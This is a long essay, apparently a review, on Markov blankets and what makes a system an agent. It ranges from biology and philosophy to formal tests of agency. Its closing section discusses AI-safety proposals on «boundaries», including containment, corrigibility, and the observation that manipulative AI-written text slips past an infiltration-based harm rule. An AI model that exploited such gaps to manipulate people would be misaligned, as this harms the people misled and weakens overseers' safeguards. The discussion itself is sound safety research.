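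A body doesn't have to be external, however. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) treats body temperature and blood glucose as internal states, with the skin as an example of a boundary. It classes them as internal because they have their own dynamics, are relatively stable and determine what the agent finds rewarding, not because of their location. The blanket condition is the same as in other applications, but relational properties are assigned differently. Whether a meal would make up an animal's shortage of glucose depends on both the meal, which is external, and the glucose, which is internal, so on this labelling the property belongs to neither side. In a robot model, or for a memory that tracks both, it belongs to the tracked side.

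An animal's fit to its surroundings can be treated like the crab's distance from its food. Weinstein imagines a soft, octopus-like animal whose only hard part is its beak. The middle of each tentacle is as thick as the beak. The animal probes a wall, and if a tentacle gets far enough into a hole to bend on the other side, the bend triggers the animal to pull its whole body through. The tentacle bends only when its thick part is in the hole, so the bend is a reliable sign that the beak will fit. The beak, tentacle and hole can all be on the tracked side, with the signal from the bend as the blanket. Weinstein resists saying that the animal "knows" it will fit, because its internal system does very little and the signal is reliable mainly because of the tentacle's shape.

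A variation on this example is harder to classify. The animal finds a hole but leaves its tentacle there while it feeds, and pulls itself through only when it smells a predator. Weinstein says the tentacle's position now replaces a memory of where the hole is. If so, the tentacle belongs to the tracking side. But "the tentacle is in the hole" is also a relation to the wall, so that relation now includes part of the tracker's own state.

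### The agent's own world

Ay and Löhr (2015) describe more precisely what the crab in the pool tracks. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. In *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, Ay and Löhr define the Umwelt through the distinctions an agent can make. Two states of the world are equivalent for an agent if every possible sequence of actions would produce the same probabilities of sensor readings from both. The agent's own world consists of classes of equivalent states. For continuous worlds, they replace the list of classes with a σ-algebra, a collection of sets closed under complements and countable unions.

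The tide pool has four states, since the crab and the food can each be at either end. If both are at the left end, the crab will usually smell food strongly, and if it crosses to the other end it will usually smell food weakly. The same is true if both are at the right end, so the crab can't distinguish these two states however it moves. Nor can it distinguish the two states in which it and the food are apart. The crab's own world therefore has just two states, "together" and "apart", which give the distance between the crab and the food but not the position of either.

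Ay and Löhr also prove that, under continuity and compactness conditions, one can always replace the world's rules with rules that use only the agent's own distinctions, without changing the probabilities of its sensor readings. In the pool, the new rule is that crossing switches the state between "together" and "apart". A world with these two states and no positions would give the crab the same experience. This is a good reason to treat the distance as a tracked property in its own right.

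But the definition covers only distinctions between states of the world outside the agent's controller. Whether the crab's memory is correct depends on both the memory and the world outside, so the definition does not cover it.

### Whether a belief is accurate

The original chain of coins, E → B → I, shows why accuracy is a harder case than distance. Let A be true when I matches E, meaning that the internal coin accurately indicates the external one. Suppose B shows heads. If I also shows heads, A is true with probability 0.9, because E probably shows heads too. If I shows tails, the probability is only 0.1. The same probabilities hold if we know E instead of I. So even when B is known, A depends on the coins on both sides.

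The table shows how much information the two sides share, given the blanket, for each place we might put A.

| Place of A | Information shared across the blanket |
|---|---|
| With I | 0.47 bits |
| With E | 0.47 bits |
| In the blanket | 0.26 bits |
| Left out | 0 |

If A is grouped with I, the two together reveal E exactly, and if A is grouped with E, they reveal I. If A is placed in the blanket, conditioning on the blanket makes I and E dependent, because A is a collider. Once an observer knows that the outer coins match, seeing one reveals the other.

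A simple rule explains why this case differs from the crab's distance. A property or relation that depends only on tracked states and the blanket can always join the tracked side, because it tells an observer who already knows those states nothing new. One that also depends on the tracker's own state can join only if the blanket already determines the relevant part of that state.

How we define holding determines whether it depends on the tracker's state. If a hand holds a cup whenever its fingers enclose the cup, holding is a relation between two tracked things. The definition can also require an active command to grip without involving the tracker's state, since the command is part of the blanket. But if holding requires an intention to keep hold of the cup, it also depends on the tracker's state.

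The exception for states that the blanket already determines matters in robotics. In the basic model of Sakcak and colleagues, a robot brain's starting state and the full history of readings determine its present state exactly. Given these, the accuracy of that state depends only on the world, so accuracy can be counted as part of the tracked side. This works only because the history contains all the information about the tracker. If the brain makes random errors of its own, as coin I does, accuracy again belongs to neither side.

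One could try to avoid the problem by putting the tracker in the world too, which would make its accuracy a property of the environment. But if the whole agent is part of the environment, nothing is left on the agent's side of the blanket. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) defines embodiment in this way, as the condition that an agent's sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment's state. A simulated agent might, for instance, need some resource to keep its eyesight sharp. This is realistic, since a brain is a physical thing that the world can damage.

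A more promising approach is to have a second agent track whether the first agent's memory is correct. Ay and Löhr consider two agents that share a common world. Each agent's outer world includes the other's controller, sensors and motor signals, so whether the first agent's memory is correct is a fact about the second agent's outer world. A biologist with an electrode in the crab's nervous system and a view of the pool could track the accuracy of the crab's memory in the same way that the crab tracks its distance from the food. But Ay and Löhr also show that any distinction the two agents strictly share must concern their common world, which contains neither agent's memory. The accuracy of the crab's memory therefore belongs to one side of a partition drawn around the biologist, but to neither side of the one drawn around the crab.

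### Whether a relation needs a place

Perhaps relations don't need a place in the partition. A partition divides up the variables of a model, and a relation is a function of those variables. Once the model includes a and f, adding d = f − a gives no new information, just as there is no need to list the difference between two people's ages if both ages are listed. The last row of the table supports this reply. If we leave A out, the blanket is exact and no information is lost, because anyone who knows E and I can work out whether they match.

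This seems right if we know which variables are basic, but the probabilities alone don't determine that. Any two of E, I and A fix the third, so a model with B, I and A contains the same information as one with B, I and E. In the model with A, A is a basic variable and E is the relation between I and A. B is no longer a blanket there, because I and A share 0.21 bits given B. Such a model could easily arise in practice, for example from a record of a forecaster's evidence, each forecast and whether it came true, but not the weather itself.

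Causal relations give us a way to choose which variables to treat as basic. Nobody can change whether the coins match without changing one of the coins, or change the crab's distance from its food without moving the crab or the food. We can change E and I separately, which is a reason to treat them as basic, and I find no comparable reason to prefer A. This method works well for someone who already has a causal model, but it is of little use to someone searching for agents in data without one.

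Weinstein gives a mathematical reason to think that some properties don't divide between agent and environment. His example has four switches, each 0 or 1. The agent's part contains switches 0, 1 and 2, and the environment's part contains switches 1, 2 and 3, so they share switches 1 and 2. At each step, switches 0 and 3 keep their values, switch 2 copies switch 3, and switch 1 becomes 1 if switch 0 or switch 2 was 1. A system is "reducible" if the new value of each shared switch is the sum of a contribution from the agent's part and one from the environment's part, where 1 + 1 counts as 0.

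A single step is reducible, because each shared switch takes its new value from one part alone. The change over two steps is not reducible. After two steps, switch 1 should be on if switch 0 or switch 3 was on at the start, but no single part contains both. If either switch alone contributes enough to turn switch 1 on, the two together give 1 + 1 = 0 and wrongly leave it off. Weinstein suggests that perception might likewise emerge from fast exchanges between agent and environment without being divisible between them on a longer timescale.

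The result is correct, but it depends on how contributions combine. Weinstein's framework also allows taking the larger of two contributions instead of their sum. Under that rule, the two-step change divides easily into the agent's contribution, switch 0, and the environment's, switch 3. Under either rule, the starting values of the two switches determine the outcome, so the example doesn't refute the view that a relation is just a function of variables.

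### Putting the relation first

Some psychologists and philosophers would object to starting with two sides. *An Affordance-Based Approach to the Origins of Concepts* explains that ecological psychology, which James and Eleanor Gibson founded, takes the organism–environment system as its main unit of analysis, rather than the organism or the brain. On this view, animals perceive affordances, the possibilities for action that their surroundings offer them.

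A step that someone can climb is a standard example of an affordance. In 1984 Warren found that both tall and short adults judged a step climbable if its height was at most 0.88 times their leg length. A 75-centimetre step is therefore climbable for someone with 90-centimetre legs but not for someone with 80-centimetre legs. Turvey defined affordances as properties of the environment. In *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System*, Stoffregen argues instead that they emerge from the whole system and belong to neither part. A critic replied that this definition would let any relation between an animal and its environment count as an affordance, including relations unrelated to action.

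The tracking reading can accommodate much of this. A leg, a step and the ratio between them can all be on the tracked side. The crab's own world, in Ay and Löhr's sense, even includes the distance between the crab and the food without including their positions. But that world reflects what the crab can distinguish, not what exists. An experimenter can move the food without moving the crab, and needs both positions to describe what happened.

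Enactivists go further than saying that animals perceive relations. According to *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they hold that perception and action constitute each other, and that perceiving consists in mastering how one's movements change one's sensations. In the crab's two-state world, for example, crossing the pool usually changes the smell. Whether the crab has mastered this regularity depends on how its nervous system works as well as on the pool, so mastery, like accuracy, isn't purely a property of the tracked side.

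The same difficulty affects some accounts of affordances. Koutamanis (2025) notes that Chemero defined them in terms of animals' abilities. Leg length is on the tracked side, but a climber's technique is partly in the nervous system that does the tracking. Maiese (2021), in *Enactivism, the Field of Affordances, and Mental Disorder*, adds that whether an object invites an action depends on the animal's goals and concerns as well as its abilities and the object's features. Two people with equally long legs can climb the same step, but it may invite only the one who wants to reach the top. If that goal is part of the tracker's state, the invitation belongs to neither side of the blanket alone.

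## What could make one side the agent

A rock warming in the sun exchanges heat with its surroundings only through its surface, so it has at least a time-unrolled blanket. Its core temperature also tracks the weather. Friston argued in 2013 that life is an inevitable property of any ergodic system with a Markov blanket. If he is right, a rock may be alive in some thin sense, but most people would conclude that an agent needs something besides a blanket.

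A cup raises the same problem, except that people make cups for a purpose. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* identifies a cup's blanket with its wall, rim and handle, though the opening at the top should count too, since steam escapes through it. The paper also holds that a cup's blanket and its user's blanket are different kinds of boundary, although both meet the same formal condition. Its account of design suggests that they differ because users have expectations about the cup's surface, which a designer shapes to suit how people will hold it, while the cup has no expectations. Because the cup's purpose belongs entirely to other people, the paper's algorithm uses the designer's requirements to help choose the blanket. If measurements of the object provide no information, the requirements alone determine what kind of blanket it has.

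Rocks, cups, thermostats and living cells are good test cases for any proposal about what to add to a Markov blanket to make one side the agent. Hardly anyone regards a rock or a cup as an agent, many biologists think a cell is one or nearly one, and opinions differ about thermostats.

### Self-maintenance

Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that a blanket is not enough to make one side the agent. Their example is two pendulums hanging from a movable beam. Each pendulum moves the beam slightly, which moves the other, and the two end up swinging in step. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the beam as a blanket across which each pendulum infers the other, but they call this "mere active inference" and deny that it makes a pendulum autonomous.

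On their account, an autonomous system must meet two conditions. It must be operationally closed, a term from enactivism meaning that its processes produce one another and the boundary around them. A cell's metabolism, for example, builds the membrane that keeps the metabolism's chemicals together. The system must also perform "adaptive active inference", meaning that it models what would follow from different actions and selects the one it expects to surprise it least. An animal that can't swim, for example, has to keep away from the riverbank without first falling in to learn the danger. A pendulum would qualify if it could jump between beams in search of those whose tiny movements revealed other pendulums.

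Rocks and cups meet neither condition. A thermostat also fails both, since it doesn't build its own parts or compare possible futures. A cell is operationally closed, and Kirchhoff and colleagues think living organisms in general are adaptive in the required sense, though it is a stretch to say that a bacterium compares futures.

The argument is weakest where it links closure to blankets. Kirchhoff and colleagues write that any system with a blanket will embody processes of self-generation, but their own pendulums are a counterexample, because neither pendulum makes the beam. Enactivists have objected that the two ideas are different. Operational closure concerns which processes produce which, while a blanket concerns what an observer could learn about some variables from others. A vacuum flask, for example, separates coffee from a kitchen without producing its own walls. Enactivists also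 see a tension between living things and the steady state that the free energy principle traditionally assumes, though versions based on paths no longer need that assumption.

The philosopher Kathryn Nave has likewise criticised the use of blankets to model how a metabolism produces itself. *The Problem of Meaning* discusses this criticism and defends a model in which every component process of an organism has its own blanket. Component A enables component B if A's active states keep B's sensory states among those B needs to remain viable. If the components all enable one another, the whole system produces itself and its boundary.

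This is an improvement because it describes dependence between processes and not just separation. However, it equates the states a component needs with the ones it usually occupies, and these can differ. Two pendulums in step, for example, keep each other in their usual rhythm, but neither would fall apart if it lost that rhythm. If B would break down without A, the explanation is that dependence, which can be stated without mentioning blankets.

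López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, treat blankets as modelling tools and define autonomy as a system's internal regeneration of its own constraints while matter flows through it. A constraint here is something like an enzyme or a membrane, which channels other processes and wears out unless the cell rebuilds it. They observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but the norms behind this stability have different origins. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees because somebody chose that temperature.

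A rock fails this criterion because it lasts without rebuilding anything, and a cup fails because it can't repair a chip. A thermostat also fails, because it regulates the room's temperature but doesn't repair its own wear. Of the examples so far, only the cell passes. A candle flame is harder to classify, since its heat melts the wax and draws in the air that keep it burning, but it doesn't make its own wick.

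López-Díaz and Gershenson think agency requires more than autonomy. In their view, an agent must also change its exchanges with the environment in anticipation of what may happen, so a cell that only repaired itself would be autonomous but not an agent. Self-maintenance may not be necessary either, since a patient who needs a ventilator to breathe is still an agent.

### Changing the terms of the exchange

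Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for agency in 2009: an agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, sometimes be the source of its interactions with them, and act according to a norm of its own. They call the second condition "interactional asymmetry". Everything exchanges matter or energy with its environment, but an agent also changes how the exchange works.

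Heat gives a simple illustration. To a first approximation,

heat flowing in = k × (outside temperature − inside temperature)

where k measures how easily heat gets through. For a rock, k depends on the stone and on the weather. A lizard changes its own k by flattening itself against a warm wall or lifting its belly off the sand. The lizard and the rock both respond to the sun, but only the lizard alters the terms on which it does so.

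Rocks and cups fail this test, but a cell passes because it can open and close channels in its membrane. A thermostat passes if it opens a window, which changes the house's k, but fails if it switches on a heater, which adds heat without changing k. Whether something is an agent shouldn't depend on that difference, which is a reason not to use the test by itself. Barandiaran and colleagues also require a norm, which excludes both thermostats because their target temperature comes from whoever set the dial.

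The condition can distinguish the two sides of a blanket, which conditional independence can't do because it still holds when the sides are swapped. The sun, for example, doesn't adjust its exchange with the lizard. But a gust of wind also changes the lizard's k, and a muscle spasm can change it without being an action. To distinguish the lizard from the wind, we have to ask what the change is for, so the asymmetry depends on the norm even in the easy cases. When two people talk, both adjust the exchange, and both should count as agents.

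### Inferring one's own actions

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, try to draw the distinctions inside the mathematics of blankets. They start with a particle, meaning an internal side and its blanket, whose most likely internal path encodes an estimate of the external path. They then define several kinds:

- An inert particle has no active states, and an active particle has some.
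- A conservative particle is an active particle whose internal and blanket states have almost no random noise, so that they always follow their most likely path.
- A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states don't directly influence its internal states, and whose internal states encode an estimate of its own actions as well as of the outside.

Friston and colleagues say that claims about minds can only concern active particles. An outsider never sees internal states directly, so they need active states to tell whether the internal states infer anything. This argument only limits what an observer could find out, so the internal states of a particle without active states could still be inferring something.

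For conservative particles, they show that the most likely internal and active paths look as if they minimise

expected free energy = expected surprise of sensations − expected information gain

The particle therefore appears to seek familiar sensations while also trying to learn about its surroundings. A strange particle must also infer its own actions from its senses. Friston and colleagues simulated an agent with a jointed arm that produces something like handwriting. Its internal states predict that a series of places will attract its finger, and the arm moves to fulfil those predictions. In effect, the agent has beliefs about what pulls its finger but doesn't represent itself as the cause.

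Friston and colleagues also claim that conservative particles in a noisy world break the symmetry between inside and outside. This answers part of the problem of exchanging labels, because the two sides can really differ in how noisy they are. But being free of noise has little to do with being an agent. If the steadier side were the agent, a heavy pendulum in turbulent air would qualify, and so would a quiet cave with a bat in it. They also mention that one can count random disturbances of the senses as fast-changing external states, which can turn a noisy particle into a conservative one without changing anything in the world.

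They compare conservative particles' behaviour to a thermostat's, and they divide a cell's blanket into membrane and filaments, as Friston did in 2013. The table extends their definitions to all four test cases. In it, the rock and the cup, like the cell, have an outermost layer that touches the surroundings and a layer beneath it that touches the interior.

| | Has active states | Almost free of noise | Active states hidden from internal states |
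|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | yes | yes | no |
| Cup | yes | yes | no |
| Thermostat | yes | yes | yes |
| Cell | yes | doubtful | no |

The results are almost the reverse of what one would want. Rocks and cups are large enough for random fluctuations to average out, while a bacterium is small enough for molecular collisions to push it around. The filaments in a cell act directly on its interior, so they aren't hidden from it. A thermostat's heater affects the controller only by warming the room, so if the controller accurately records the temperature, the thermostat seems to meet the definition of a strange particle. Running a wire from the heater back to the controller would make the thermostat an ordinary particle, even though the controller would then have more information. One could redraw the cell's partition around a deeper part that the filaments don't touch, but would need a reason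 for choosing that part.

Friston and colleagues say only that strange particles "may be apt" for describing sentient behaviour, and they point out a limitation. An observer sees a fish searching for food, but the fish, as a strange particle, believes that the water happens to carry it towards food. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* explains why. A strange particle has beliefs about external states and about its actions, but none about its own internal states, so it can't represent that those internal states cause its actions. The paper adds a second set of internal states, behind a blanket of their own, that encode beliefs about the first set. A particle with both sets can believe that it causes its own actions, and the paper identifies this belief with a sense of agency.

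The same paper distinguishes having a blanket from being "cognitive", which earlier work conflated. Any particle has a blanket for as long as it exists, but it is "cognitive" only if its internal states encode beliefs about the outside. The distinction is sensible, but here it makes tracking the criterion for agency, and by that criterion the beach is a better candidate than the crab. A sense of agency is also a demanding requirement for a cell or a fish.

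### Behaving differently when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions had different effects. The definition is meant to exclude things that produce a good result by accident. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, but it wouldn't be a different size if the pipe were wider. Since the rock's actual behaviour is perfect, one has to ask what would happen in other circumstances to tell that it isn't an agent.

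In the smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Because of ice, it ends up on the side it chose only with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows what the mouse should do if someone changes p or q.

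| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

An experimenter who doesn't know that the mouse is an agent, or what it wants, can find out as follows:

1. List the variables: the direction chosen, the position reached, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. Give each one a "mechanism" variable that describes how it comes about. These are the mouse's decision rule, p and q.
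2. Change one thing at a time while holding everything else fixed, and draw an arrow to whatever responds. The decision rule responds to p and to q, but neither p nor q responds to the decision rule.
3. Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether it gets any. The mouse no longer responds to p, so it cares about its position only as a means to something else.
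4. Look for anything that depends on getting the cheese. The model contains nothing of the kind, so there is no connection to cut, and the mouse's response to q can't be a response to some further consequence.
5. Make the ice throw the mouse left or right at random, whatever it chooses. It no longer responds to q, so it had been responding because its choice made a difference.
6. Label the direction a decision and the cheese a utility, which is something an agent values for its own sake. Assign both to the same agent.

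The mouse has to be able to notice each change, so the experimenter keeps the change in place for many trials and records the mouse's decision rule once the rule has stabilized. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies decisions and utilities if, among other assumptions, agents always choose optimally and the experimenter can alter every mechanism at will.

The test gives the right answer for the crab and the beach. If turning left no longer brought the crab nearer to food, the crab might learn to turn right, but the sand would still take the shape of the crab's tracks, whatever effect that had. Both sides can also pass the test. If a farmer keeps moving the cheese to wherever the mouse isn't likely to look, both the farmer and the mouse should pass.

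Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Watt's governor presumably gets the same two answers. So does a cup, because a potter who found that clay dissolved in hot water would use something else. A rock isn't an agent even together with the erosion that shaped it, because the erosion would have shaped it the same way if pipes were wider. None of the other proposals separates rocks from cups so clearly.

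By this test, a cell is much like a thermostat. A bacterium whose receptors steer it towards sugar would probably keep swimming towards it even if sugar became poisonous. Over many generations, mutants that swam away would take over. The lineage therefore adapts, but the individual cell adapts only as far as it can adjust within its lifetime.

### Evolution and the choice of variables

As with the bacterium, some of what looks like an organism's purpose may come from its ancestry, which the free energy principle has trouble representing. In a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' paper, Walter Veit and Heather Browning argue that defenders of the principle neglect evolution and have no convincing account of how minimising free energy relates to an organism's fitness. Kirchhoff and colleagues had described natural selection as a form of Bayesian model selection that reduces free energy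 over evolutionary time, but this redescribes selection more than it explains how free energy relates to fitness.

Pacific salmon swim upstream, spawn and die. This helps them reproduce but ends their self-maintenance, so the relation between the two isn't obvious. A defender can reply that dying upstream isn't surprising for a salmon, given what salmon are like. That is true, but the reply takes for granted what salmon are like, which selection explains. The example also counts against treating self-maintenance as the only norm an organism can have.

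*Discovering Agents* lets the modeller decide whether to include a creation process. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that other modelling choices also affect the result. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the position becomes the utility, and the mouse seems to value the right-hand square for its own sake. If the modeller leaves out the choice of direction, the position becomes the decision. The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In a common type of machine learning system, an "actor" chooses actions using reward predictions from a "critic". A detailed model of this system contains two agents and a coarser one contains only one, and Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

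*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more basic objection. Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, and one can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables. Their algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example only when the model includes them. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to run the procedure on raw data. It is less serious for an experimenter with real ice and cheese, who can tell in practice between changing the ice for a month and moving the mouse once. But the paper is right that somebody has to supply the distinction between mechanisms and other variables.

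### Which proposals need a blanket

Only the proposal based on kinds of particle needs a blanket, because Friston and colleagues define a particle by its blanket. To identify self-maintenance, we only need to know which processes produce which. A cell with a slightly leaky membrane may have no exact blanket, but it still rebuilds the membrane. Interactional asymmetry requires two interacting things and a way to tell them apart, which need not be statistical. Critch's self-perpetuating decision process, which combines self-maintenance with choice, doesn't obviously require conditional independence either.

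The test in *Discovering Agents* works even where no blanket exists. Suppose the farmer who puts out the cheese also feeds the mouse, and is generous on some days and stingy on others. The mouse's hunger is then correlated with the presence of cheese in a way that its senses and movements don't account for, so they don't screen the mouse off from its surroundings. The experimenter can still change the ice and the cheese independently of the farmer's mood and watch what the mouse does.

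A blanket could still help locate an agent that some other test has found, though Pearl's rule gives an odd answer even here. If we count the mouse's choice and its decision rule as internal, the blanket consists of the mouse's position, the slipperiness of the ice and the rule that places the cheese. Only whether the mouse gets the cheese is left outside. The ice and the cheese rule are in the blanket because the mouse responds to them, which is how the experimenter recognised the mouse as an agent.

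## Boundaries around people and machines in AI safety

AI safety researchers want to define boundaries so that they can state what an AI system should leave intact in a person or a society. They also need to define the AI system's own boundary, because confining, correcting or shutting down a system requires deciding which parts belong to it. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, lists eight problems that a good definition might help solve. One is containment, which means letting an AI affect the world only through approved channels. Another is corrigibility, which means building an AI that cooperates when its creators try to correct it.

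Boundaries appeal to Critch partly because an AI might respect them without first working out what people want. Preferences vary from person to person, whereas different observers could in principle measure the same flow of information and agree on the result. He speculates that colonies of living things tend to develop norms of respecting boundaries for this reason, and thinks it may be possible to prove a theorem about this.

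### Critch's definition

Critch defines a living system by four properties:

- It is a part of the world.
- It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior, which he calls the viscera, from the rest of the world.
- The boundary has active features, which direct influence outwards, and passive features, which direct influence inwards.
- The boundary and the viscera together carry out a decision process that perpetuates these four properties.

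Everything outside the viscera, active boundary and passive boundary is the environment. For a person, the brain might belong to the viscera, the movements of the hands to the active boundary and the light on the retina to the passive boundary. These parts needn't be separate regions of space. At each time step, the states of the viscera (V), active boundary (A), passive boundary (P) and environment (E) together make up the complete state of the world, without overlap.

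Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of the work on factored space models, objected in a comment that some features don't divide neatly into active and passive. In a handshake, for example, both people control where their hands are. Garrabrant would let the active and passive parts overlap. Critch instead uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to determine whether the viscera or the environment controls a feature more. This always gives an answer, but Garrabrant doubts that the resulting categories are natural.

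Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how far influence bypasses the proper channels:

infiltration = MI(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = MI(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

V′, A′, P′ and E′ are the states one step later. Infiltration is the information the environment provides about the next state of the viscera and active boundary, beyond what the present states of the viscera, active boundary and passive boundary already provide. One can average both quantities over time or take their maximum. If both are zero, the only remaining influences are those that Friston's scheme allows.

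Suppose a fair coin is tossed every second out of a person's sight, and nothing the person senses, does or remembers helps to predict the result. In a random 10 per cent of steps, a copy of the result reaches the viscera directly, along with a flag that marks it as a copy. The next state of the viscera then carries 1 bit of information about the coin in those steps and none in the others, so the infiltration averages 0.1 bits per step. Without the flag, if the viscera held a random bit in the other steps, the bit would match the coin only 55 per cent of the time, and the infiltration would be about 0.007 bits per step. If the person's eyes already registered the result, the infiltration would be zero even if a copy also reached the viscera some other way.

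These formulas avoid the problem with memory because they compare one step with the next. The internal and external coins that both remember a past toss share 0.32 bits given the blanket's present state. Their infiltration is still zero, because the present blanket coin provides all the available information about the internal coin's next state. Critch's measure is therefore closer to the mechanical claim about boundaries than to the statistical one.

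The measures don't determine which side is the living system. If we swap V with E and A with P in the formula for infiltration, we get

MI(E′, P′; V | E, P, A)

which is exfiltration with the variables in a different order. A person's infiltration is their surroundings' exfiltration. The decision process therefore has to supply the difference between the two sides.

Critch represents this process by a decision rule, which takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for V′ and A′. The rule doesn't take the environment as an input, so it can't be exactly right if there is any infiltration. If we measure its error by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the options Critch suggests, the best possible rule has an error equal to the infiltration. With the leaking coin, no rule can have an error below 0.1 bits per step. The system perpetuates itself if its own behaviour doesn't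 stop the rule from describing it well later. An animal that walks off a cliff fails this condition, because the rule soon stops describing it well.

This doesn't fully break the symmetry either. Critch also defines a parallel "situation rule", which predicts the environment and the passive boundary and works exactly when exfiltration is zero. An environment that keeps its situation rule valid is hospitable to the system. A rock warming in the sun also has a good decision rule, because its present surface and core temperatures predict its next core temperature well, and the rock does nothing to make the prediction fail. Critch requires only that a rule have the right inputs and outputs. Excluding the rock would mean restricting the rules to those that deserve to be called decisions, and the mathematics doesn't specify which rules those are.

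### Crossing and violating

Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. He imagines two paramecia (single-celled organisms) named Alex and Bailey. Alex opens its boundary to exchange DNA but leaves Bailey's decision rule to determine whether Bailey opens too. If Bailey opens, DNA crosses both boundaries without violating either. If Alex forced the same DNA into Bailey, it would violate Bailey's boundary.

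Infiltration could be equally large in both cases, because something from outside changes Bailey's interior directly in each. Measuring infiltration can reveal a crossing, but deciding whether the crossing was a violation also requires knowing what Bailey's decision rule would have chosen.

### Harm as infiltration

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) drops this distinction and defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket, in the hope of turning this into a safety rule for AI. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) had proposed the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), that people can find a set of understandable features of possible futures such that keeping all of them near zero makes existential safety very probable. According to *«Boundaries» for formalizing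 an MVP morality* (2023), davidad would represent most of these features as violations of Markov blankets. He finds this target attractive because it is much less ambitious than giving an AI all of human values.

*Formalizing «Boundaries»* acknowledges that people leak all the time. Viruses get in from the air, and faint fields from the brain get out. It answers that people actively try to reduce this leakage, which is true but doesn't tell an AI how much leakage to tolerate. The number of bits is a poor guide. If there is a one-in-a-million chance per step that a burst of radiation kills a person without their sensing it first, the infiltration is about 0.00002 bits per step, less than a four-thousandth of what the harmless coin contributes. Taking the maximum over time instead of the average doesn't help, because mutual information is already an average over all possible histories. Poison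 put into a person's body at the same dose in every possible history would add nothing to the infiltration, because mutual information depends on variation between histories.

Davidad gives a better definition in a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024). An action pierces a boundary if it makes a model that respects the boundary predict worse, relative to the best model that allows influences to cross it. Applied to a single event such as the fatal burst, the model that respects the boundary gives the effect a probability of one in a million, while the other model predicts it with near certainty, a difference of about 20 bits. A leaked coin makes a difference of only 1 bit. Davidad also has in mind a model of how people typically function, so constant poisoning could count as a violation too, but somebody has to specify what is typical.

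The table shows davidad's answers to some test cases that another commenter raised.

| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | Davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | probably not | ordinary sound arrives through the senses |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | almost surely not | separate rules must guarantee food and water |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | definitely not | an omission has no counterfactual impact |
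| Enclosing someone's house in concrete | probably | people can normally walk out into the street |
| Showing someone a manipulative advertisement | maybe | it depends on whether the influence is of a familiar kind |

The boundary rule allows starving a person, since that doesn't pierce their boundary. This is uncomfortable, but davidad never intended the rule to be the only one. The advertisement is more troubling for AI safety, and he calls it a weak point. Whatever an AI writes reaches people through their eyes, so the infiltration is zero however manipulative the text is. He suggests, among other things, forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. That would close the gap, but it would also rule out every AI assistant that is both superhuman and autonomous.

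A virus raises the same difficulty at a smaller scale. One commenter notes that a cell often takes in a virus through its own machinery, much as it takes in nutrients, and doesn't see how to call only the virus's entry a violation without mentioning preferences. Harm can also occur without anything crossing the victim's boundary. Another commenter imagines Bob hurting Steve by creating and tormenting minds that Steve would care about, without Steve ever finding out.

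One response is to extend a person's boundary to cover the people and things they care about. According to a further comment, however, a boundary that wide would overlap with everyone else's, and people would have to cross it constantly. Whether a crossing was acceptable would then depend on implied consent rather than on the boundary. This objection seems right unless some intermediate boundary could allow ordinary life, which the wide one forbids, without leaving the easy ways to hurt someone that a narrow one does. Nobody in the discussion describes such a boundary.

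### Choosing and finding the boundary

A rule about human blankets also needs to specify which blankets count. In the same discussion, a commenter argues that a friendship, a family and a company each behave somewhat like a single being and so have boundaries of their own. The post's author replies that people don't value many of the blankets they could in principle find. That is surely true, but choosing blankets by what people value relies on the values that boundaries were supposed to replace.

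A comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) suggests using law and custom to set the boundaries in some cases, such as property and a town's authority. An AI that follows boundaries the law already protects would be easier to deploy. But the law is least settled where a definition would be most useful, as in the commenter's examples of euthanasia and when a fetus gets a boundary of its own.

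*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests using causal discovery to find boundaries in practice and refers to the intervention test of *Discovering Agents*. Its author asked a member of the research group behind *Discovering Agents* whether that work could find agents in the real world, and the answer was roughly "possibly". The boundary would have to follow people as they move, which a structural blanket can't do. An AI that intervened in people's lives to locate their boundaries might also violate those boundaries by doing so.

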